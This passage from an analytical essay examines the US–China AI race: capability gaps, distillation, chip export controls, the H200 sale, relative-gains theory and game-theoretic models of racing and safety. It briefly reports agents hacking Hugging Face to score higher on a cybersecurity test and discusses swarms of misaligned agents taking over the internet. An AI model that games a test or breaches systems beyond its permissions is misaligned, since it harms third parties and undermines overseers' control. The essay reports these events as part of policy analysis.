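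These percentages mean less than they seem to because the ratings behind them have no natural zero. The ratings come from Arena, a website where people see two anonymous answers to the same question and vote for the better one. Arena turns the votes into ratings like those of chess players. In March 2026 the best American model was rated 1,503 and the best Chinese one 1,464, according to The Next Web (2026). The 39-point difference is 2.7 percent of 1,464. If Arena added 1,000 points to every rating, the difference would be 1.6 percent, even though voters' preferences would be the same. On the usual chess formula, a 39-point lead means that voters prefer the American model's answer about 56 percent of the time.

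The gap between American and Chinese models is easier to interpret in months. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many tests into one score. It found that every model to hold the top score since 2023 was American, and that Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, with a range of four to 14. The data run to December 2025, when Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 154.0 and the best Chinese model 145.3. Epoch AI also reports that the top score has risen by about 14 points a year, so the 8.7-point difference amounts to seven or eight months.

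The American lead has grown and shrunk since then. DeepSeek's R1 briefly matched the top American model on Arena in February 2025, before the United States pulled ahead again. In April 2026 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested DeepSeek's V4 Pro and found it about eight months behind the best American models (CAISI, 2026). DeepSeek's own report had been more favourable, according to The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*. Chinese models then improved quickly over the summer. Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 6 percent in June, down from an average of 10 to 15 percent over the previous year, according to ChinaTechNews's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). In July the Chinese company Moonshot announced Kimi K3, which beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12 of the 35 tests Moonshot chose to publish, according to scaling01's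 *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026). But by November some Chinese companies were falling behind schedule.

The United States has stayed ahead of China in AI for at least three years by repeatedly replacing its best model, though each model usually leads its Chinese rivals for less than a year. A company can charge high prices while its model is ahead, so the lead has economic value. But keeping the lead requires constant investment, and a country that stops investing will probably lose it within a year or so. Some people expect self-improving AI to make the lead permanent, a possibility that matters mainly for military power.

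### How the knowledge spreads

Sometimes the leading company publishes its advances. In 2017 Google researchers described the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google, as Arbel and Tokson recount. Companies also release *open-weight* models, publishing the numbers that make up a trained model so that anyone can run and modify it. DeepSeek built smaller versions of R1 on Meta's open Llama models, and Meta reportedly set up teams of engineers to work out how DeepSeek had made R1. Knowledge flowed in both directions, and American companies gained from Chinese work.

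A company can also learn from a rival's model without the rival's consent. In *distillation*, a developer sends many questions to a stronger model and trains its own model to give similar answers. The developer never sees the stronger model's weights, but it avoids much of the work of finding out what a good answer looks like. Anthropic has accused three Chinese companies of obtaining more than 16 million exchanges with its models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In September 2026 the FBI and two other US agencies said that six Chinese companies had been extracting "capabilities worth billions" this way since 2024, as Osmonbekov reported in *Fortune*. China's foreign ministry called the accusations groundless. But a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents found increasingly sophisticated use of American models' output, according to AsiaOne's *China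 taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026).

A company can hide its methods more easily than the fact that they work. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, meaning one that works through a problem at length before it answers. OpenAI revealed little about its methods, but o1 showed rivals that extra computation at this stage, which researchers had long suspected would help, was worth the money. Four months later DeepSeek released R1, which scored 139 on Epoch AI's scale, between the small version of o1 from September (137) and the full version from December (143).

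Arbel and Tokson conclude that racing ahead often speeds up the competitors. This depends partly on what the leader does. Google could have kept the transformer to itself, and American companies can make distillation harder, as they appear to have done recently. Z.AI, a Chinese company also known as Zhipu, planned to release GLM-5.5 in November 2026 but missed the date partly because of better safeguards against distillation, according to an anonymous source in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). This is one person's account of one delay, and Z.AI has since released a smaller model that it says matches models three or four times its size. Still, the report suggests that a leader can slow diffusion, although a company cannot sell a product while hiding that it works.

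Distillation does not explain all of China's progress. Chan told Congress that it improves models only to a limited extent and that Chinese researchers publish real innovations, such as versions of attention (the step in which a model works out how the parts of a text relate to each other) that need less computation. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) separates capabilities that China produces with its own computers, talent and data from those it gets from the United States through distillation, smuggled chips or espionage. If the American contribution is large, a slowdown in American progress would also slow China's, and today's gap in months is a poor guide to how quickly China would catch up if the United States paused.

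### Are customers locked in?

A lead in a product can outlast the lead in knowledge if customers cannot easily leave. Telephones have *network effects*, meaning that each new user makes the service more useful to the others, so the biggest network tends to grow bigger. Other products create *lock-in*, where customers may stay even when a rival is better because switching takes time and money.

Arbel and Tokson find few network effects in AI models. A person who asks a model to draft a contract gains nothing from the millions of others who use it, and many companies can switch suppliers with modest changes to their software. The market also looks competitive at the top, since the best models of four American companies were within 25 Arena points of one another in March 2026. Stanford HAI thinks this narrow gap shifts competition towards cost and reliability.

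Models may become harder to replace as companies hand them longer tasks. A firm whose AI agent has spent a year learning its files and habits may not want to train another. An AI company with more users also sees more of the mistakes it needs to fix. Arbel and Tokson concede that there are strong arguments on both sides about whether lasting advantages will emerge. Prices and market shares over the next few years will provide better evidence than leaderboards, which don't show how many customers have left.

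Krugman's aircraft example depended on a market with room for only one maker, and the AI market already has room for more. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) contrasts three leading American companies with dozens of Chinese ones that take turns leading. When DeepSeek became widely known in early 2025, American technology shares lost about $1 trillion. Investors had apparently expected large future profits and now thought a Chinese competitor might take them away. If that loss had become permanent, much of it would have reached customers as lower prices.

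American companies still earn far more from their models than Chinese companies do, because they sell access while many Chinese companies give their models away. Chinese models have overtaken American ones in total downloads on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, but free downloads bring in no revenue. China may expect to profit elsewhere. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) presents open models as reinforcing China's industrial dominance. If cheap models help Chinese factories build better robots, Chinese manufacturers could win export markets in machinery and would then be hard to displace.

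### Chips, profits and scarce computing power

Leads in hardware last much longer. To print the smallest circuits, chipmakers need machines that use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only ASML, a Dutch company, sells them. Arbel and Tokson consider EUV and stealth aircraft the strongest counterexamples to their argument, because leaders in both fields have stayed ahead for decades. Software engineers can learn a great deal from a published paper, but a paper is much less useful for building a machine that requires parts only a few suppliers can make and skills people learn over years on the factory floor.

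The United States has pressed for a ban on selling EUV machines to China, so Chinese factories use older equipment that prints each layer in several passes. This produces fewer working chips from each wafer, and each chip costs more. A laboratory in Shenzhen has built a prototype EUV machine, but Chan expected it to take years to become commercially useful. The United States has 74 percent of the world's AI computing power, according to a White House report that Osmonbekov cites. Four American companies planned to spend $650 billion in 2026, mostly on data centres, while Alibaba planned to spend $53 billion over three years.

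The economic case for treating AI as a zero-sum contest is strongest in the chip market. Nvidia designs most of the world's advanced AI chips and made a profit of about $120 billion in the year to January 2026, far more than it would earn if it had many competent rivals. If a Chinese company took over Nvidia's foreign business, the United States would lose income that no American customer would gain. These profits also give the United States a reason to keep selling to China, since customers who cannot buy from Nvidia will look for another supplier. Nvidia had at least 90 percent of the Chinese market for AI chips before 2023. After several rounds of American export controls, Chinese chips had nearly 41 percent in 2025.

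Many companies can use the same AI model at once if each has the computers to run it, but a chip in a Chinese data centre is not available to an American one. While factories cannot meet demand, countries therefore compete for a fixed supply of chips. Prices in November 2026 were consistent with this. On 19 November, a US rule began to restrict Chinese companies' access to large amounts of computing power from advanced American chips in overseas data centres. The Business Times reported that the hourly price of renting one of Nvidia's B300 chips fell 7 percent, from $7.72 at the end of October to $7.19 in late November, while Asian data centres looked for American clients to replace Chinese ones. A one-month fall could have other causes. The scarcity should ease as factories expand, so this rivalry is probably strongest in the short run.

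### Invention and adoption

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, thinks that how widely a country spreads a technology matters more than whether it has a lead. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), he argues that the technologies with the largest effects in past industrial revolutions were general-purpose ones, such as electricity. They raised productivity gradually as many industries learned to use them, so the advantage went to the country that spread them most widely. The usual explanation, by contrast, is that a country rises by dominating the newest industries and collecting the profits while its monopoly lasts.

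In the late nineteenth century, for example, Germany led the world in chemicals, one of the most advanced industries of the time, but the United States became the leading economy. Ding argues that this happened because American manufacturers in many industries adopted machine tools and interchangeable parts, and because the country trained large numbers of ordinary mechanical engineers who could use them. He gives a similar account of Japan, which excelled in consumer electronics and memory chips in the 1980s but did not overtake the United States, where computers spread more widely through the economy. If the theory holds for AI, a few months' lead in the best model matters much less than how many hospitals, factories and small firms use AI well.

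The theory is based on a few historical cases, and AI may spread faster than electricity did. Factories had to be rebuilt around electric motors, but an office can start using a model in an afternoon. Changing how the office works takes longer, so Ding thinks skills and institutions will still matter.

China's policies are closer to Ding's advice than America's are. Chan described a national programme, "AI Plus", that aims to bring AI into manufacturing, health care and government, and a push for robots that draws on China's strength in electronics. Rapley (2026), in *America and China are stuck in different AI races*, compares the United States to a sprinter and China to a marathon runner. But Ding has argued that China is better at producing new technology than at spreading it through its economy, so it may struggle to carry out a policy of adoption.

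Adopting AI creates much less economic conflict than monopolizing its invention. A Chinese hospital that reads scans faster takes nothing from an American one, and may even provide it with better software. Babic and Wong stress this feature of AI, but they go too far in inferring that the competition resembles a stag hunt, a game in which players do best by cooperating. Whether cooperation is best depends on what each side wants, and two countries that can share a technology may still care which of them becomes more powerful. Ding's theory, which is about the rise and fall of great powers, gives governments less reason to fear losing income if a rival builds the best model, but a government that wants to stay ahead could read it as a reason to compete over adoption.

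### The H200 sale

When a government must choose between selling technology to a rival and protecting its lead, its choice is some evidence of whether it sees the contest as zero-sum. On 8 December 2025, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers, with the US government taking a 25 percent cut. The H200 trains and runs advanced AI models, and the US had restricted exports of such chips to China since 2022. Senator Elizabeth Warren was among those who accused Trump of selling out national security.

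In January the Commerce Department put the policy into effect. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption that it would refuse such exports with a case-by-case review. Applicants had to meet conditions on security and on supplies to the American market, including a limit on sales to China of half the volume sold to American customers. The government collects its fee as an import tariff, probably because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports. The chips are made abroad and must enter the United States for laboratory testing before they go to China, and the government charges 25 percent when they arrive, according to Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy* (2026). Trump proclaimed the tariff a few hours after a House committee finished a hearing called "Winning the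 AI Race Against the Chinese Communist Party", according to Mayer Brown (2026), a law firm.

In a strictly zero-sum contest no sale can benefit both sides, so the United States would have no reason to sell China, at any price, a chip that China would gain from buying. By offering to allow sales of Nvidia's H200 for a 25 percent fee, the Trump administration acted as though the contest was not strictly zero-sum, at least for this chip. The H200 was already a generation behind Nvidia's best, and a limit on volume protected American customers. Both facts suggest that the administration worried about its relative position but still thought it could gain from trade.

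The sales can also be read in a way that fits the race frame better, as a move to keep Chinese companies buying American chips so that they have less reason to help Huawei improve its own. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) reports that Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, lobbied for the sales and later called conceding the Chinese market "a disservice to our country". On this reading, Beijing had reason to resist the sales. Roy's *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US* (2026) reports that by January David Sacks was complaining that China was "rejecting" the H200 and outfoxing American strategy. But lobbying and the wider trade negotiations with Beijing could also account for the decision, so it is weak evidence about what anyone in Washington believed.

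Nvidia eventually sold $2.4 billion worth of these licensed chips in China in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, on which a 25 percent charge would come to about $600 million. In November the company said it had stopped shipping them and had no current plans to resume. Colette Kress, its interim chief executive, gave no reason (Reuters, *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China*, 2026). The rule on overseas data centres, which took effect in the same week, is hard to explain on commercial grounds, because it loses American chipmakers customers, and it came from the same department that had eased the H200 policy ten months earlier.

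## Does military rivalry make the race real?

The rule on overseas data centres makes more sense as a way to gain security than income. That motive is consistent with Krugman's argument, since he accepted that countries are rivals for power. Two countries can both grow richer, but only one can have the stronger army. If AI determines which one does, the race frame could fit military power but not most of the economy.

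Even hostile states sign agreements, though. Around 1990, political scientists argued at length about when they refuse.

### The debate over relative gains

In the 1980s many American scholars thought that the main obstacle to cooperation between states was cheating. If two states would both gain from an agreement, they needed institutions that would catch whoever broke it. Joseph Grieco, a political scientist, answered in *Anarchy and the Limits of Cooperation* (1988) that a state may refuse even a deal that both sides would keep. No world government protects states from one another, so a partner that gains more today may be a more dangerous enemy tomorrow. Grieco wrote a state's satisfaction with a deal as:

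U = V − k(W − V)

In Grieco's model, a state's satisfaction with a deal is its own gain minus k times the gap between its partner's gain and its own, where k measures how much the state minds that gap. If a deal gives country A 4 units and country B 6, A's satisfaction is 4 − 2k, so A signs if k is below 2 and refuses if it is above 2. Grieco expected k to be higher between old enemies than between old allies, higher for security than for prosperity, and higher when states can easily turn their gains into power.

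This formula rearranges to (1 + k)V − kW, so the partner's gain counts against a deal k/(1 + k) times as heavily as the state's own gain counts for it. That fraction is the rivalry coefficient ψ. It is two thirds when k is 2 and stays below 1 however large k becomes, so even a very suspicious state in Grieco's theory will accept a deal that benefits both sides equally. His states care a great deal about who gets the larger share, but they are not in a zero-sum contest.

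Duncan Snidal showed in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation* (1991) that the relative-gains problem shrinks quickly as the number of states grows. If each state cares only about how its own gain compares with the average gain of the others, and a deal gives state A 8 units and state B 12, A will refuse it in a world of two states because it ends up 4 behind. If there is a third state, which gets nothing, the others' average is 6, so A comes out 2 ahead. With ten states the average is about 1.3 and A is almost 7 ahead, while states that stay out of such deals fall behind those that sign them.

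Robert Powell's *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory* (1991) argues that a state that cares only about its own welfare should mind its partner's gains only if the partner could profit by using them to attack. Suppose a deal gives A 4 units and B 6, and would make B strong enough to seize 30 units from A. If B would lose 20 units by fighting, it will attack, so A should turn down the deal to avoid losing 30. If B would lose 40, it will not attack, and A can accept the deal. A's goals are the same in both cases, so whether it should mind B's gains depends on how much B would lose by fighting.

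### Why AI looks like a hard case

The United States and China build nearly all frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time, so AI is close to Snidal's two-state world. Unlike a trade deal, a slowdown requires the countries that sign it to give something up while outsiders catch up. That difference should matter little while no third country is close behind.

The worry about relative gains is easy to find in Washington. Quaggin (2026), in *US ‘superhero’, China ‘supervillain’ in global AI contest*, reports that the chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee and Senator Jim Banks warned in June 2026 that China was eroding America's lead. Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, expect the same worry in Beijing. They argue that China will reject any deal that leaves it permanently in second place, so the United States must be ready to use threats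 to encourage a mutual deal.

It is less clear how easily AI converts into military force. In an interview with the newsletter ChinaTalk, Amodei compared very capable AI to a new country of 10 million people, all Nobel Prize winners in any field, who could control swarms of drones and analyse intelligence. But Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, pointed out that drones also need minerals, factories, energy and trained crews. He argued that a place on a leaderboard matters much less than a specific gap, such as China being able to hack American weapons while the United States could not detect the attack or recover from it.

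The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026), which takes a more hawkish position, made a related point. It recommended judging Chinese AI by what it can do rather than how far behind it is, and found that Chinese systems can already contribute meaningfully to offensive hacking. If a Chinese model can break into a power station, the station is at risk even if an American model is better. A lead therefore protects the United States only if it can use its better model to find and fix the weakness first.

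Powell's condition is the hardest to judge. Nuclear weapons make war between the United States and China so destructive that, by his reasoning, neither country should worry much about the other's gains. The argument fails if AI could let one side disarm the other, and it is weaker for conflicts that might not go nuclear, such as a cyberattack or a blockade of Taiwan.

### The case for staying ahead

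In September 2026, US treasury secretary Scott Bessent gave an extreme version of the case, saying that if China pulled away on AI, "nothing else would matter" (ChinaTechNews, *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win*, 2026). Amodei's version is more interesting because he also wants the industry to slow down.

Support for that call had been growing all summer. In June Anthropic said it would expect to slow or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same, which would require several laboratories in several countries, according to BizPac Review's *Anthropic calls for slowdown in global AI development* (2026). In July OpenAI's agents hacked the model-sharing site Hugging Face while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Altman told a podcast that society might need time to "harden" against new capabilities, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma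 as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The same month, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one became necessary, according to Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026).

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei (2026) called for a slowdown and gave two reasons for changing his mind about the pace of AI. The first was that AI had begun to help build its successors, and progress had sped up drastically since about the summer. The second was that the Hugging Face attack had shown what misaligned agents could do together. He feared that within six to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could use a network of hijacked computers to take over the entire internet.

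Amodei wanted companies to take enough time to align and safeguard each model, but he did not propose halting training. He set out three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators the same access as employees, which Anthropic committed to doing immediately. Companies in democracies would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes such agreements difficult. Democratic governments would then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance.

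In an argument that Bauschard quotes, Amodei said China limits how far the democracies can slow down without a global deal. He agreed with Bessent that a Chinese lead would pose "grave danger" to the United States and the world. He expected projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party to run risks that American companies carefully prevent. Even if those projects avoided an accident, he thought, they could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones. Amodei concluded that American companies can slow down only by the amount of their lead over these projects, or China could pull ahead.

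Amodei thought that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. But in Stanford FSI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, and the New Frontier of Artificial Intelligence in National Security*, Tarun Chhabra, who works on national security at Anthropic, put the American lead at six to nine months. Under Amodei's rule, the democracies acting alone could not get the time he wanted. Chhabra thought the lead would be about 18 months if Chinese companies could not distil American models. This explains why Amodei called for tighter chip controls and a crackdown on distillation along with a slowdown, since a longer lead would give American companies more time to spend on safety.

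Within nine hours, three of Amodei's rivals had endorsed the essay. According to a timeline reproduced in *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About* (Mok, 2026), Musk wrote "Dario is right", Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier", and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the essay pointed towards the right path. They endorsed slowing down, but their brief messages do not show whether they also accepted Amodei's limit on the slowdown.

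The limit does leave room for a bargain. Amodei's rule lets American companies slow down until China catches up, and Goldstein and Salib think China would refuse only a deal that keeps it behind permanently. Rough parity satisfies both conditions. But parity would be hard to measure and easy to upset, and Bessent wants to keep the American lead. He told the Economic Club of New York in June that China getting ahead was AI's biggest risk. Seth (2026) reported in *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says* that Bessent also thought China was willing to discuss AI only because the United States was ahead.

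### How a small lead could become a lasting one

American leads in AI models have mostly lasted less than a year, so a Chinese lead might be just as brief. Self-improving AI is the main reason to think the next lead could last longer. When AI does part of the research, each better model speeds up work on the next.

Suppose the United States and China have equal computing power and equally good methods, neither learns from the other, and China is exactly six months behind. When Chinese AI becomes good enough to speed up research, Chinese research speeds up just as American research did six months earlier. China therefore reaches every milestone six months after the United States.

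However, the value of those six months depends heavily on how fast AI is improving. At the recent rate of about 14 points a year on Epoch AI's scale, six months is worth about 7 points. If self-improvement made progress ten times faster, six months would be worth about 70 points, or five years of progress at the recent rate. The leader's advantage would be very large but brief, unless it used those months to stop its rival from catching up, for example by sabotaging the rival's data centres.

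The lead in time can also grow if one side has more computing power. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, estimated that the United States has about nine times as much AI computing power as China, and that a leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times as much as its Chinese counterpart. Because some experiments depend on the results of others, Parrack thought that 3.5 times the computing power might make research only about 1.9 times as fast. At that pace, the American laboratory would do as much research in one year as the Chinese one could do in almost two.

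Arbel and Tokson doubt that any of this would last. Technologies usually run into diminishing returns, and AI models need ever larger increases in computing power for the same improvement. If each step is much harder than the one before, self-improvement fades and a six-month lead becomes worth less. They also expect hardware, industrial capacity and electricity to limit progress eventually, and China may have the advantage in some of these. Parrack added that the American lead would be an illusion if China could steal the finished models, and that American laboratories were not on course to secure themselves against a hostile state.

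AI progress sped up in 2026, and AI itself contributed. According to a research centre at Fudan University, Anthropic reported that the length of task its models could handle was doubling about every four months, from about four minutes in March 2024 to about 12 hours. But this growth does not show whether the returns to self-improvement will diminish before a lead becomes decisive, and the case for racing regardless of the consequences depends heavily on whether they will.

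### Winning, deterrence and control

Arbel and Tokson argue that superpower arms races do not end with a winner, because new weapons give a temporary advantage and then spread. A country could win for good only by conquering its rival, permanently destroying its ability to do AI research, or threatening it with annihilation until it gave in. They think officials who want such a victory should say so openly instead of talking about a race. Their objection weakens the slogan "whoever wins AI wins" more than it weakens Amodei's argument, which requires only that falling behind China would be dangerous. That could be true even if the contest never ends.

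The danger depends on the *winner's advantage*, meaning how much better off the first country to get there is than the second. Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, in *Against Racing to AGI* (2025), question whether the country that won the race to AGI could completely dominate the others. One reason for doubt, given by Arbel and Tokson, is that many of China's nuclear weapons are not connected to networks, so even a very advanced AI might not be able to disable them by hacking.

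This is a problem for supporters of racing for dominance. If AI cannot disarm a nuclear power, the winner will still face a nuclear-armed rival, and if AI can, the rival has a reason to attack while its weapons still work. For this reason, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum count nuclear instability among the main drawbacks of racing. The argument is weaker against Amodei's example of drones, because nuclear weapons have not prevented conventional wars. A country with far better drones might win a war over Taiwan that neither side was willing to make nuclear.

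The leader may also fail to control what it builds. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing would make technical safety research less likely to succeed, and that cooperation, perhaps with some deterrence, would bring most of the benefits of winning at much lower risk. Amodei once had a similar fear, warning in 2017 that a race between the United States and China could create "the perfect storm for safety catastrophes to happen", according to The Cairo Review.

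Bauschard accuses Amodei of contradicting himself by warning that AI may escape human control while assuming that Chinese AI would obey the Chinese state. This is not quite fair, since Amodei considered both possibilities and thought China would be dangerous either way. His description of American companies is easier to criticize. He wrote that they are carefully preventing the alignment risks that Chinese projects will run, but an American company's agents carried out the attack that alarmed him, and he said that similar, less severe incidents had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. If American companies are not much safer than Chinese ones, an American lead protects the world from Chinese domination but not from an accident.

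### What China wants

The case for racing also depends on whether China is trying to win the same race. Kyle I. Chan told a House committee in April that Chinese policymakers do not aim to achieve AGI (*Testimony of Kyle I. Chan, Ph.D*, 2026). Their plans and spending are consistent with this. They have an AI Plus programme to spread AI through the economy, and they have made robots and other AI with physical bodies a major priority in the latest Five-Year Plan and a key target of a new $138 billion state venture fund.

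Some of this could be a response to limited resources. Chan said that Chinese companies emphasise efficiency partly because they lack chips and capital. Government priorities could shift if computing power became plentiful, so China's present policy is better evidence of what Beijing can do with its current resources than of what it would do with nine times as many computers.

Chan noted that some Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, do talk about AGI. At Alibaba's annual conference in September 2025, its chief executive, Eddie Wu, called AGI a certainty and only a beginning, and said the final goal was artificial superintelligence. In his three-stage plan, AI would first learn to reason from human knowledge, then act in the world to help people, and finally improve itself and surpass them. Amodei worries about the same kind of self-improvement.

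Wu runs Alibaba, which sells cloud computing, and a speech about superintelligence helps justify the company's spending to its investors. The government did not set his goal, but that may not matter if a Chinese company reaches superintelligence. The state could then take control of the system, and Washington would find it hard to rule that out.

China's government also has military aims that do not require AGI. Chan said that its military and security agencies have long wanted AI for both attack and defence. American generals therefore have good reason to plan for Chinese drones and hacking tools. Chan's evidence mainly undermines the stronger belief that Beijing is racing to build a single, decisive system and that the United States must build it first.

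### How fear of a race can start one

A state that misreads a rival's aims can change them. Robert Jervis explained in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978) that a state's defensive measures alarm its rivals most when attacking is easier than defending, which makes waiting dangerous, and when outsiders can't tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. The second condition applies to AI, because a model that finds software flaws for engineers to repair can also find them for hackers to exploit. The first may apply too, if people expect the side that gets advanced AI first to be able to disable the other.

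Chips provide the best-documented example. Chan traced China's current push for its own chip industry to two sets of American restrictions. The first Trump administration stopped the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC from making chips for Huawei and kept EUV machines out of China. The Biden administration restricted exports of advanced AI chips and chipmaking tools in 2022 and 2023. American officials presented the later controls as protection against Chinese military AI. Chinese officials responded with a programme that Chan compared to the Manhattan Project, and the latest Five-Year Plan calls for "extraordinary measures" to break through the controls. China had wanted its own chip industry for decades, but the controls made that goal much more urgent. American officials can now cite the programme as evidence that they were right to worry about China.

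Actions that are neither military nor aimed at China can also have this effect. In May 2017 AlphaGo, a program built by Google's DeepMind, beat Ke Jie, the Chinese champion at the board game Go. Arthur Herman of the Hudson Institute, a conservative American think tank, describes the match as the moment that galvanised Beijing. China published its national AI plan less than two months later. Officials could hardly have written the whole plan in that time, so the match probably raised the plan's priority more than it changed the contents.

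Even a proposal to slow down can look like a hostile move. Four days after Amodei's essay, *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) collected Chinese experts' reactions for the *Global Times*, a Communist Party newspaper. Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst, said that a leader who finds it harder to stay ahead wants "everyone else to slow down". Others thought that the executives who wanted a slowdown and the officials who opposed one shared the aim of containing China. A party newspaper has its own reasons for printing this, so the article is weak evidence of what Chinese leaders privately believe. But the experts had a basis for linking the slowdown to containment, because Amodei had asked for both a slowdown and tighter controls on China in the same essay.

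Chan's account of chips shows that American policies provoked a response, but not that American talk of a race would have provoked one by itself. Talk could still matter by changing how each government interprets the other's actions. Triolo argued in The Cairo Review that officials in both countries may come to believe that the first to reach AGI gains a decisive strategic advantage, large enough to dominate everyone else. A government that believed this could consider attacking its rival's data centres before the rival gained that advantage. Beijing might also act against Taiwan, where TSMC makes the chips that American companies need. Neither response would make sense to a government that saw AI as a contest with no end point, in which a rival's lead might last seven months.

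## When does rivalry make it rational to cut safety?

A government that expects a rival's lead to last seven months has less reason to take risks than one that expects it to last forever. Researchers can calculate how much less using game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, and they have built models of an AI race since at least 2013. They disagree about whether cutting safety is rational, mainly because they assume different things about how bad it is to lose and what happens if nobody races.

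### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, µ (mu). It then chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (full precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. The winner's AI is safe with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

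A safe win is worth 1 to a team and a disaster is worth 0. If a rival wins safely, the team gets 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. A team with e = 0 does not care who wins, while a team with e = 1 considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that n teams compete and nobody knows how capable any of them is. All of them choose the same level of safety, and each has a 1/n chance of winning. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε (epsilon), its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e to that team, since it matters who wins only if the AI turns out to be safe. But the team already had a 1/n chance of winning, and if it wins, its AI is now more likely by ε to cause a disaster. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the loss:

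s × e/µ = 1/n, so s = µ/(e × n)

If the formula gives more than 1, teams take full precautions.

Suppose two teams are racing, and both enmity (e) and the importance of capability relative to cutting corners (µ) equal 1. Each team chooses a safety level of 0.5, and the race ends in disaster half the time. If enmity falls to 0.5, both teams take full precautions and there is no disaster. With five teams, full enmity and µ still at 1, the risk is 80 percent. But enmity is dangerous only if cutting corners gives enough of an advantage. If µ is 2, two teams take full precautions even with full enmity.

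Armstrong and colleagues also found, to their surprise, that teams take more risks when they know more. If every team knows every other team's capability, the leader sets its safety at its lead divided by e, which is just low enough that the runner-up gains nothing by cutting its own safety to overtake. A leader with a narrow lead therefore takes large risks. With two teams and µ = 1, full information raises the chance of disaster from 50 to 67 percent when e is 1, and from 0 to 42 percent when e is 0.5. If this is right, the small gap between the best American and Chinese models is bad for safety, and so are the public leaderboards that measure it. However, Armstrong and colleagues noted that secrecy can make it harder to build the trust an agreement needs.

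This model assumes that somebody always builds the AI, so teams can be careful but cannot agree to wait. It also assumes that a disaster is never worse than the victory of a hated rival. Later models drop both assumptions.

### Prisoner's dilemma or trust dilemma?

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accepted, as supporters of racing do, that the first state to build superintelligence gains a decisive military advantage and that states are rational, well informed and mainly concerned with their own survival. They argued that these assumptions make racing extremely dangerous for three reasons. A rival may attack before it loses its nuclear deterrent. A system that could defeat a superpower's armed forces could also defeat those of the country that built it, if that country lost control. And whoever controlled such a system at home would be too powerful for a democracy to restrain.

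Katzke and Futerman concluded that if states see these dangers, they face a *trust dilemma*, in which each side prefers restraint if the other is restrained and defects only for fear that the other will. In a prisoner's dilemma, a state would defect even if it were certain of the other's restraint. To cooperate, states in a trust dilemma therefore mostly need to know what the other is doing, while states in a prisoner's dilemma also need a penalty for cheating or a change in what they stand to gain.

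Katzke and Futerman thought verification was feasible because a superintelligence project would look very different from civilian AI and be separate from the rest of the economy. That is doubtful now, since the companies most likely to build superintelligence make their money selling AI to ordinary customers. Katzke and Futerman's argument against racing also applies only to people who expect a decisive advantage. Someone who expects a large but temporary military lead has less to gain from racing, but may also fear a loss of control much less.

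Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, built a model that allows for these differences. Some of them work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on developing superintelligence until it is safe, but anyone can check their mathematics. Two states each choose whether to race or pause, and four quantities determine which choice is better:

- The capability gap, Δ (delta), is how far one state is ahead of the other.
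- The winner's advantage, W, runs from 0, when losing safely is as good as winning, to 1, when the winner takes everything.
- The cost of catastrophe, C, compares losing control of a superintelligence with winning safely. At C = 1, the catastrophe is as bad as a safe win is good.
- Technological uncertainty, σ (sigma), measures how weakly a lead in capability predicts who will win.

Depending on these quantities, the states end up in one of four situations, which Roussel and colleagues call worlds. In Safe Harmony, both pause because they fear catastrophe more than defeat. In Trust, each pauses if it expects the other to. In Preemption, which includes the prisoner's dilemma, both race, although they may know this will probably end badly. In Subversion, the leader pauses and the state behind it races.

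Their formulas give the boundaries between the worlds. For two equally capable states with W = 1 and σ = 0.1, the winner takes everything and small differences in speed matter a lot. Both race if C is below about 1.6. Between about 1.6 and 8.9 they are in the world of Trust, and above that each pauses regardless of what the other does. If σ is 0.2, Trust begins at a C of about 0.8, because a shortcut is less likely to decide the race.

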